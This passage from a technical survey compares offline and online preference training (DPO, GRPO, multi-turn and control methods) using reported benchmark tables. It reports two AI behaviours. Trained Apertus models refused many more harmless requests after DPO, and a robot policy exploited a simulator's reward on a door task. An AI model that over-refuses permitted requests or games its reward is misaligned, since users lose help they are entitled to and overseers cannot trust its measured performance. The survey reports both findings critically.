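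*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) describes a stronger case for offline data. The task was to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what the model had learned in pre-training. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters rarely gave the passage's answer on their own, so GRPO had few good samples to reward. A dataset can include that answer even if the model would rarely write it. Five versions of GRPO raised a grounding score of about 0.56 by 0.004 to 0.036, while DPO made the largest gains in every comparison.

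Online DPO would presumably have the same difficulty as GRPO on this task, as the exploration theory of Xie and colleagues predicts. If the policy gives the wanted answer once in 1,000 attempts, even a set of eight samples will include it less than 1% of the time.

### Online DPO in a released model

Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used fixed preference pairs written by outside models. The Swiss project Apertus used verifiable rewards, offline DPO and online DPO in the same family of models, and published enough detail to compare the methods. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus 1.5, which has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

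Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and then preference training. For preference training, the developers used online DPO alone on the 8B model and offline DPO followed by online DPO on the 70B model. In the online stage, the 8B model wrote 12 responses to each of about 243,000 prompts, and the 70B model wrote eight. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The developers did not train a reward model. Each run took less than 12 hours, although the 70B run used 144 computing nodes.

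The offline pairs instead came from 24 other models, with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt, and a larger judge scored the answers on four qualities. The best and worst answers were far apart, with average scores of 4.9 and 1.1. One small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, produced 38% of the losing answers. The judge was also one of the 24 models and produced 22% of the winning answers, so it may have favoured its own.

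Xu, Turki and colleagues isolated each method's effect on instruction following by starting several runs from the same supervised 8B model. IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements, such as a format or a word limit, and Multi-IF does this over several turns and languages.

| Training after the supervised stage | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Offline DPO | 80.0% | 77.2% |
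| Online DPO | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6% | 84.5% |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, even though the reinforcement learning stage had programs to check each requirement and its prompts included requirements taken from IFEval. Online DPO had only a judge's general assessment of helpfulness. The judge was not very good at assessing precise instruction following. On a benchmark for judges, it ranked the right response first in only 46% of items testing that skill, though each item may have included several wrong responses. Its labels were evidently still good enough to improve the model.

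The difference between offline and online DPO here has more than one possible cause. The online run used the model's own current responses, but it also used a different judge and fewer criteria. The changes in judging probably mattered less, because the developers found that the smaller, newer Qwen model was at least as accurate as the larger one on three benchmarks, and that the four qualities were strongly correlated.

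A broader comparison from an intermediate version of the 8B model is less favourable to online DPO. Across the development benchmarks, the supervised model averaged 51.4%, offline DPO 54.0% and online DPO 54.6%. On six held-out benchmarks, the averages were 49.3%, 50.8% and 52.0%, in the same order. Online DPO scored 83.9% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for offline DPO, but only 38.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.9%. Adding offline pairs to every online update gave the best averages, at 55.5% on the development benchmarks and 53.8% on the held-out ones.

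Xu, Turki and colleagues nevertheless chose online DPO alone for the 8B model. When they repeated the comparison on the final supervised versions, the mixture did no better, and they did not think its earlier advantage justified adding another data source.

A mistake in their early sweep of learning rates for online DPO also provides some evidence. The starting model wrote all the responses, so the runs trained on the model's own responses without refreshing them. The best run gained 4.4 points over the supervised model, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on other models' responses, but the two runs with other learning rates gained only 3.2 and 3.3. A policy's own responses therefore do not guarantee better results if they are never refreshed.

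### Why the 70B model needed offline DPO first

Xu, Turki and colleagues found that the online DPO settings that worked on the 8B model failed on a larger one, the supervised version of the earlier Apertus 1.0 70B. The average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, and scores fell from 60.5% to 44.3% in coding and from 27.2% to 20.7% in mathematics. A lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty prevented most of this decline and raised the overall average from 46.3% to about 49%.

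An additional problem for Apertus 1.5 70B was that reinforcement learning had already shortened its responses from 367 to 253 tokens. The developers compared three kinds of DPO, starting from the model after reinforcement learning. In the table, degenerate outputs are responses that break down, for example into repetition.

| | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Online DPO with added offline pairs |
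|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0% | 56.1% | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| Chat | 19.5% | 39.5% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Instruction following | 88.5% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |

Offline DPO had the highest average, mostly because it doubled the chat score, but it made instruction following worse and did not reduce degenerate outputs. Online DPO did better on those two measures and worse on chat. Its chat score was probably lower because it could only choose among the short responses the model already wrote, while the offline pairs contained long answers by other models. But online sampling includes the model's own degenerate outputs, which the judge can then mark down.

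Running offline DPO and then online DPO kept most of the benefits of each. The released 70B model's outputs average 495 tokens, and 3.3% of them are degenerate. Preference training raised its AlpacaEval score from 25.9% to 59.4% and lowered its IFEval score by only one point.

Online DPO alone might still work at 70 billion parameters. The online run in the table used a learning rate that had already done badly on Apertus 1.0 70B, and the final recipe used half that rate. The published sweeps include no online run with gentler settings from the same starting point. Learning rates and penalties chosen on a small model may be too aggressive for a larger one.

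Preference training raised the average across 37 benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model, but some of the improvement reversed an earlier decline. The 8B model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had fallen from 50.8% to 27.6% during reinforcement learning, and online DPO raised it to 75.5%. That increase accounts for 1.3 of the 5.5 points the 8B model gained on average.

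Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On a difficult set of such prompts, refusals rose from 7.6% to 79.0% in the 8B model after online DPO, and from 24.7% to 67.6% in the 70B model after both kinds of DPO. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the exact rates mean little, but such a large increase is a serious side effect. It is also surprising, because the judge in the online stage scored responses only for helpfulness.

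## Language agents and conversations of several turns

A language model that runs code, searches the web or negotiates with a customer alternates between writing text and reading replies from outside. Annotators usually judge how the whole attempt turned out, so a preference pair consists of two trajectories, and one label covers every turn in both, including the replies the policy didn't write. The label doesn't show which of the policy's decisions affected the outcome.

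### Training on the model's text and not the tool's

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. In each turn, the model reasons in words and then either writes code for the interpreter to run or gives its final answer. An attempt lasts at most six turns.

Multi-turn DPO sums the log-ratios, between the policy and the reference policy, of the tokens that the model wrote. It masks the interpreter's output in the loss but keeps it in the model's context. Given the same code, the output is equally probable under both policies, so its probability cancels. Ordinary DPO on the full text instead includes the probabilities that the language model assigns to the output. It therefore trains the model to predict what the interpreter returned in winning attempts and to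 assign lower probability to what it returned in losing ones. Bad code can return long, strange messages, and learning to predict them can harm the model's reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three sets, one per round. In each round, they sampled 30 attempts per prompt, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model, and used a program to check the final answers. They discarded attempts in which the last code run had failed but the model still gave the right answer, since the model had probably memorised that answer. They then paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one, which produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. After every round, they updated the reference policy to the latest model. The table shows accuracy for Gemma-1.1-it-7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems.

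| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct attempts only | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Iterative DPO without masking | 81.7% | 48.9% |
| Multi-turn DPO, one round | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Multi-turn DPO, two rounds | 82.5% | 49.7% |
| Multi-turn DPO, three rounds | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO, three rounds, fixed reference policy | 79.9% | 48.0% |

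Masking raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points on both benchmarks for each of four base models. Each gain alone is close to the sampling error, which is about one point on GSM8K, but all eight are positive.

Xiong and colleagues did not do a separate offline run. The first round comes closest, because supervised versions of the model generated all its pairs. Two further rounds added about two points on each benchmark, but they also brought new prompts and more updates, so fresh attempts may not account for the whole gain. With a fixed reference policy, three rounds gave worse results than one. They suspect that moving further from the starting model is safe here because checking an answer is more reliable than judging a chat response.

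MATH accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.5% when the current model wrote all 30 attempts. By the last round, 76% of attempts were correct, up from 47% in the first, and they had become less varied, so including some older attempts helped keep contrast in the pairs. Raising the number of attempts per prompt from six to 12 increased the share of prompts with a usable pair in the first round from 60% to 83%. It also raised the final MATH score from 49.2% to the same level as with 30 attempts.

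Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The supervised and trained models solved about the same share of the problems when given more than 16 attempts at each.

### Shopping, science and household tasks

The masked loss weights every turn equally, whereas DMPO, the loss that Shi and colleagues derived from a penalty on visited states, gives early turns more weight and corrects for trajectory length. They tested it in three simulated text environments: online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). In each pair, the preferred trajectory came from an expert and the rejected one came from the model after supervised fine-tuning.

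Many of the losing trajectories repeated actions or contained meaningless words. With these trajectories left in the data, DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, though most of the differences were small. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average reward on WebShop, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.641 with DPO and 0.666 with DMPO. On ALFWorld tasks similar to those in training, DPO scored higher, with 0.474 against 0.433.

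Shi and colleagues then removed the bad losing trajectories and compared DMPO with other methods, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Unseen" tasks are of a different type from the training tasks.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

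DMPO did at least as well as iterative DPO with less interaction with the environment. It used one fixed set of losing trajectories, whereas iterative DPO kept exploring for new ones. However, each test set has only about 200 tasks, and only the result on seen ScienceWorld tasks shows a sizeable difference. The comparison with PPO is weaker because the PPO scores come from an earlier paper.

Cleaning the data improved results more than changing the loss did. Removing the bad trajectories raised DMPO's score on seen ScienceWorld tasks from 0.619 to 0.724, while switching from DPO to DMPO on the uncleaned data had added only 0.018.

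### Judging a conversation as a whole

People may reply differently to the same message, whereas Python usually returns the same result for the same code. Xiong and colleagues point out that their loss is biased when responses vary in this way, and that correcting it would require a learned value function, which would make the direct method more like reinforcement learning.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, built a method for conversations that uses a value function. An annotator compares two finished conversations that began from the same context, because judging single turns can mislead. For example, a chatbot that asks a clarifying question looks less helpful than one that answers at once, even when the question leads to a much better answer later.

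Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), doesn't assume Bradley–Terry scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, after allowing for a KL penalty. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. For a reply $y$ in conversation state $x$, let $Q_t(x,y)$ be the probability that the finished conversation will beat a separate conversation by the current policy $\pi_t$, minus the expected penalty. The update is

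$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y|x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_t(x,y)},$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η the size of the step. The first two factors blend the reference policy with the current one, and the third favours replies that lead to winning conversations. This is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits how far each step moves from the last solution. Suppose both policies give two replies 50% each, and that the replies lead to wins 70% and 50% of the time. With η = 2, and ignoring the penalty inside $Q_t$, the first reply's probability rises to 60%.

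Shani and colleagues proved that, with exact values and a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. The proof allows for random replies because $Q_t$ averages over them. But MTPO maximises the chance of winning a comparison rather than the average reward, so it would favour a risky action that usually wins.

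The version for neural networks is less like DPO than its name suggests. It samples two new conversations per context, uses a preference model to judge which is better, and trains the policy by reinforcement learning with a value network. The preference model is trained beforehand on a fixed set of comparisons. It compares pairs of conversations rather than scoring each one, but it is still a separate evaluator that can become outdated as the policy changes.

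In the main test, a T5 teacher model with 770 million or 3 billion parameters tried to teach a topic to a simulated student. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example conversations, labelled the pairs and judged the results. The best version of MTPO beat a multi-turn form of RLHF, which used a learned reward model, in 71% of comparisons at the smaller size and 86% at the larger. Both methods used fresh conversations, so the result reflects the difference between comparing conversations and scoring them, not the effect of fresh data. Multi-turn RLHF beat RLHF trained on single-turn judgements in 55% of comparisons at the smaller size and 82% at the larger.

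In a second test, the model sold cars to a simulated customer, with the sale price as the true reward. Reinforcement learning on the price itself reached 58.4, and MTPO with a learned preference model reached 58.6. RLHF with a learned reward model reached only 53.2, even though the labels came from a Bradley–Terry model, which is what RLHF's reward model assumes. Shani and colleagues suggest that preference models may generalise better, but they didn't test why.

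### Which turn deserved the label?

Whole-trajectory DPO has a credit assignment problem. If an agent makes nine good decisions and one that makes the task fail, DPO lowers the probability of all ten. Over many pairs, the good decisions should also appear in winning trajectories and their probabilities should recover, but long tasks provide few pairs relative to the number of decisions.

The same is true of GRPO when the only reward comes at the end. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's gradient is a weighted average over pairs of correct and incorrect trajectories. Each pair pushes the policy in the same direction as it would in DPO, but with a different weight.

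One approach splits each preference pair into steps to get more detail from it. The current policy attempts each question four times, and the algorithm picks the best and worst attempts by correctness, with small deductions for extra turns and tool calls. It then matches similar steps in the two attempts, according to the action, the tool and the contents of the agent's memory, and applies a DPO loss to each matched pair. It also gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its benchmarks covered search (Bamboogle and 2Wiki), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and competition mathematics (AIME24).

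| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| DPO with step-level pairs | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Step-level pairs improved DPO by 13 to 15 points. But coarse credit assignment can't fully explain why whole-trajectory DPO did so badly, because Flow-GRPO also gives every turn the same final reward and did much better. Some of the gap may be because GRPO learns from all the attempts in a group, while DPO here used only two of the four.

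The step-level labels are also partly guesses, because nobody judged the individual steps. A poor step in a winning trajectory still counts as better than a good step in a losing one. The matched steps also come from different states, so the normalising constants in the DPO derivation don't cancel. The method seems to work as a useful approximation, perhaps because matching removes some irrelevant differences between two long attempts.

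A learned value function can instead estimate how well the task will probably end after a given reply. In Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, this estimate turns a problem of many turns into a series of single-turn ones. The procedure, IterPO, runs in rounds:

1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. Label each reply with the final reward, discounted by the number of turns until it arrived. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal worth 0.8 two turns later gives a label of 0.65.
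3. Train a model to predict these labels from the conversation so far and the reply.
4. Run ordinary single-turn GRPO with that model as the reward model, then deploy the new policy.

Step 4 needs no user or simulator, because the value model already estimates how the conversation tends to turn out after each reply. By a classical theorem, the new policy is at least as good overall if, in every state, its replies are at least as good as the old policy's when the old policy handles the rest of the conversation. This holds because switching policies one turn at a time never lowers the expected result. However, the value model's estimates have errors, and they are least reliable for replies unlike those in the recorded conversations.

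Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both the agent and its partner. Each of four rounds used 400 conversations. The closest direct method was a multi-turn version of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The table gives average discounted reward on new scenarios.

| Method | Craigslist | Ultimatum | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Alliance |
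|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Multi-turn KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Multi-turn PPO | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| GRPO on separate turns | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

IterPO performed best on five of the six tasks, and KTO on the other. Looking ahead helped little on Craigslist, where the two sides bargain only over price, and more on Deal or No Deal, Job Interview and Alliance, where they can trade one issue against another. IterPO's agents learned to concede items worth less to them in exchange for items worth more.

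This comparison is weak evidence against direct methods, because KTO received less information than IterPO. KTO's labels recorded only whether the two sides agreed, while IterPO learned from the value of the deal. On Craigslist and Alliance, more than 95% of IterPO's conversations ended in agreement after one round of training, and at that rate an agreement label gives almost no information about bargaining skill. DPO trained on pairs of better and worse deals would have been a fairer comparison.

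### Is online interaction worth its cost?

Fresh trajectories take longer to collect than fresh chat responses because the agent has to wait for tools, and they can also cost more because some tools charge fees. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OffSeeker* for research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web repeatedly. Fifty steps of GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate from published training details that search fees came to over $2,900 for another agent, WebExplorer, and over $4,300 for a third, DeepDive.

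OffSeeker is an agent trained entirely offline. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 33,000 trajectories produced with stronger models, then trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. To create the pairs, the fine-tuned model generated several trajectories per question, a language model scored them, and each of the two best was paired with each of the two worst. The pairs were therefore on-policy when DPO began, but they were not regenerated during training.

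The table compares OffSeeker with agents that used online reinforcement learning. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart.

| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | Supervised | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| OffSeeker, 8B | Supervised, then offline DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
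| WebExplorer, 8B | Online reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| DeepDive, 9B | Supervised | – | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepDive, 9B | Online reinforcement learning | – | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| WebSailor-V2, 30B | Supervised | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-V2, 30B | Online reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

Zhou and colleagues compared OffSeeker with WebExplorer on six benchmarks, and each won three. OffSeeker also beat WebSailor, an older 32-billion-parameter agent, by 26.6 to 25.5 on BrowseComp-ZH. Offline training can therefore produce a competitive small agent. However, OffSeeker achieved most of its performance before DPO, which added between 1.0 and 3.9 points across the six benchmarks, so the result is better evidence for good supervised data than for offline preference learning.

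Before-and-after scores are more useful for judging online training because they compare versions of the same model. Online reinforcement learning barely changed DeepDive's BrowseComp scores but raised WebSailor-V2's by 11 points, and by 16 on the benchmark's Chinese version. Whether the interaction is worthwhile seems to depend heavily on the model and the training set-up. No study in this comparison ran offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO from the same starting model, so the value of fresh trajectories for research agents is still uncertain.

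Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but that covers only training. The supervised data and the DPO pairs together required at least 54,000 trajectories. Their synthetic questions took about 11 tool calls each, so at their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, collecting the data could have cost around $600 if every call were a search. That is more than the 50 GRPO steps cost. The saving comes from others being able to reuse the data, which Zhou and colleagues have released, while trajectories from an online run are most useful to the policy that produced them.

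A company whose agent already talks to customers gets fresh conversations from its deployed model anyway, and IterPO needed only 1,600 conversations over four rounds. The main drawbacks for such a company are the days or weeks between updates and the risk of trying an unfinished policy on real customers, neither of which arose in the simulated negotiations.

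## Simulated control tasks

Researchers have tested preference learning for control mostly in simulators, on tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or a robot arm open a drawer. They use simulators because a simulated robot can fail thousands of times without breaking anything, and new trajectories take only computing time.

Simulators remove the need for human annotators. Each task has a reward function, which the experimenters hide from the learner. A program sums this reward over two short segments of behaviour and labels the one with the higher total as better. After training, the experimenters score the policy with the same reward function or count how often the robot succeeds, so they can measure how much performance a method loses by learning from comparisons.

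The results may not carry over to human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods with human labels and with a program's labels. Two performed similarly with either kind, but the third, which used a reward model, did much worse with the program's labels.

Most benchmarks also check only whether the robot completes the task, not whether it does so in the way a user wants. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately, for example by checking whether a robot that puts down a mug also turns the handle outwards. But it states preferences in words and teaches them through demonstrations, so it doesn't yet compare ways of learning from labelled pairs.

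### PEBBLE, the standard reward-model-based method

Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced PEBBLE in 2021, and later papers usually treat it as the method to beat. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, ran it as follows:

1. Let the policy explore for 9,000 steps without any labels, driven by an artificial reward for exploring.
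2. At regular intervals, pick pairs of 50-step segments from the stored experience and have the annotator label them. Three reward networks predict each label, and PEBBLE chooses the pairs on which they disagree most.
3. Train the reward networks on all the labels so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. A segment's score is the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps.
4. Recompute the reward of every stored step with the updated networks.
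5. Continue training the policy on the stored experience with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that earlier versions of the policy took.

Step 4 is necessary because the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Relabelling lets PEBBLE keep using its past experience instead of collecting it again. PEBBLE is also online in both ways that matter for a reward model, since the current policy keeps adding experience and the annotator keeps labelling new segments until the budget runs out.

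PrefPPO, another common baseline, is the approach of Christiano and colleagues with PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needs new experience for each round of updates, so PrefPPO uses simulated time less efficiently than PEBBLE and is easier to beat.

Typical budgets are 50 to 500 labels for locomotion and 2,500 to 10,000 for object manipulation. A person could supply 10,000 labels in 8 to 14 hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported. The table shows how PEBBLE performed with perfect labels, relative to SAC trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means equal performance on average over all of training, so slow learning lowers the score even if the final policy is good.

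| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with a dynamics-aware reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Robot arm, pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Robot arm, pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
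| Robot arm, sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Robot arm, sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The last column shows a variant by Metcalf and colleagues that also trains the reward model's internal features to predict what happens next. That task needs no labels, so the features can learn from all of the policy's experience. The average score rises from 0.46 to 0.64. The results in individual rows are less certain, because scores varied widely over the ten runs and another version of the same idea collapsed on both robot-arm tasks. A reward model can evidently make up for some missing labels with unlabelled experience. A direct method has no reward model to improve in this way, although it could pre-train the policy itself.

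### Contrastive preference learning on a robot arm

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning (CPL) on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. CPL fits the policy to labels based on regret. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut 64-step segments from them. CPL then learned offline from pairs of these segments.

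The main reward-model-based baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the same pairs and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the policies received exact positions as input and each segment appeared in one comparison. The two methods were about equal when the policies received camera images instead. CPL also trained 1.6 times as fast on images and used less than a quarter of the parameters, because it needs only a policy.

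CPL did best when the program labelled every possible pair of segments. When it learned from images with these labels, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth. This result depends on labels that are easy to get only in a simulator. The 2,500 segments form about 3.1 million pairs. People could get the same labels by ranking the segments, but even an efficient sorting method would take roughly 28,000 comparisons.

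Hejna and colleagues also compared CPL with PPO, which collected 3.84 million new steps while training against a learned reward. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even though it used 4 to 25 times as much data in total. The comparison was between an online reward-model-based method and an offline direct one, so it does not measure what fresh trajectories would add to CPL. Hejna and colleagues also found PPO very sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty, so better tuning might have changed the result.

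A smaller test used 100 or 500 human labels per dataset on two locomotion tasks. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three of the four datasets (109 against 89 on one of them) and lower on the fourth (48 against 72). Because there were so few labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The network compares whole segments and does not score individual steps, so they do not count it as a reward model. It is still a separate learned evaluator, which makes this version of CPL resemble DPO with labels from a preference model.

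### Distance from preferred segments

The method of An and colleagues, direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), also trains a preference predictor on a small labelled set and uses it to label a much larger one. (DPPO is a different method from DPO and PPO, despite the name.) Instead of log-probabilities, it compares distances. The distance $d(\pi,\tau)$ between a policy and a segment is the average gap between the action the policy would take in each state and the action in the recording. For a preferred segment $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$, training minimises

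$$-\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,d(\pi,\tau^-)-d(\pi,\tau^+)\big),$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting it below 1 keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour, as in CPL, whose λ correction Hejna and colleagues adapted from this one.

An and colleagues tested DPPO on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for control tasks, with 100 to 500 human labels per task. All the training was offline. The reward-model baselines used Preference Transformer, a stronger type of reward model than P-IQL's, followed by either IQL or CQL, which are reinforcement learning algorithms.

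| Tasks | Reward model with CQL | Reward model with IQL | DPPO | IQL with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, six datasets | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand, two datasets | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen tasks, two datasets | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

About four fifths of DPPO's 11-point lead over IQL in locomotion came from the two datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot. IQL's results on those datasets varied greatly from run to run. In a related test with 200 labels, IQL learned to stand still.

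On the pen tasks, DPPO also beat IQL trained with the true reward. The true reward contains at least as much information about the goal as any preference label, so DPPO's advantage must come from how the policy learns. An and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning algorithms struggle to estimate values when an action consists of 24 numbers, one for each joint of the hand. If so, part of DPPO's lead over the reward-model baselines reflects a weakness in offline reinforcement learning rather than in reward models.

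### Which policy produced the segment?

CPL scores each action as if the best possible policy took over afterwards. In a recording, the policy that took the action usually continues, so a good first action can lead to a bad result if that policy is poor. If the data come from several policies and don't show which one acted, the same action can lead to both good and bad results, and the learner may treat the difference as random.

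Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, correct for this by recording which policy π produced each segment. Their method, PPL, measures regret by what that policy could be expected to achieve, $Q^\pi$, instead of by $Q^*$. They prove that

$$Q^\pi(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\big[\log\pi^*(a|s)-\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\big],$$

where $\bar D$ is the discounted sum of the KL divergences between π and the optimal policy over the states that follow. The first term is CPL's. The second accounts for the mistakes that π is likely to make later. As in CPL, the policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$. In practice, PPL estimates the second term from the next few steps of the same segment. This draws the policy towards the policies behind preferred segments and away from those behind rejected ones.

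The offline tests used the same six MetaWorld tasks as CPL, but with new recordings. These came either from one policy per task or from a mixture of a weak policy and a better one. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

| Recordings and labels | Imitating preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, every pair labelled | 58.4% | 50.9% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
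| One policy, one comparison per segment | 55.4% | 51.1% | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Two policies, every pair labelled | 42.7% | 34.1% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Two policies, one comparison per segment | 44.0% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

PPL averaged 3 to 8 points higher than P-IQL, the reward-model baseline, but won only 14 of the 24 comparisons. It led by up to 36 points on picking an object from a bin, and it lost to P-IQL in all four datasets on opening a door. Cho and colleagues note that PPL earned the highest total reward on the door task despite its low success rate, so a policy can evidently exploit even the simulator's "true" reward.

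CPL did worse here than imitating the preferred segments, although it had beaten P-IQL in the experiments of Hejna and colleagues. The main difference was in the data. Cho and colleagues kept the part of each episode after the robot had succeeded, which the earlier recordings left out, and their labels may have been noisier. On the original recordings, CPL and PPL performed about equally. How experimenters prepare the recordings can therefore affect whether a direct method beats a reward-model-based one.

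It is also unclear why PPL improved the results. As in the CPL experiments, the labels came from a fully trained policy's estimates of regret, so they seem to fit CPL's assumption better than PPL's. The extra term may help mainly by keeping the policy close to good recorded behaviour.

### Inferring the task from a representation learned in advance

Reward models and direct methods normally learn the task from scratch. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first learn how the environment works from recordings with no rewards or labels, then use preferences only to identify the task.

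The first stage learns forward–backward representations. The backward part gives each state a vector $B(s)$ of up to a few hundred numbers. The forward part predicts which states the agent will visit later. For every direction $z$ in the same vector space, they provide a ready-made policy that is approximately optimal for the reward $B(s)^\top z$, so specifying a task only requires choosing $z$.

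To choose it, the method averages the state vectors in each segment, which gives $b^+$ for the preferred segment and $b^-$ for the other, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\cos(z,b^+)-\cos(z,b^-)\big).$$

This finds the direction pointing towards preferred segments and away from rejected ones. A second stage then adjusts $z$, the representations and the policy together.

Because $z$ contains the weights of a linear reward, choosing it amounts to fitting a very small reward model to features learned in advance. Yang and colleagues derive their loss from Bradley–Terry in this way, although they describe the method as learning without a reward model. "Reward-free" in their title refers to the first stage, in the older sense of learning about an environment before receiving a task.

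In the main tests, a program labelled 2,000 pairs per task. The recordings came from an agent that had explored for novelty, so they contained little skilled behaviour. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each body, out of a maximum of about 1,000. LiRE and OPRL use reward models, and OPRL can also choose which pairs to label.

| Body | DPPO | LiRE | OPRL | Forward–backward method |
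|---|---|---|---|---|
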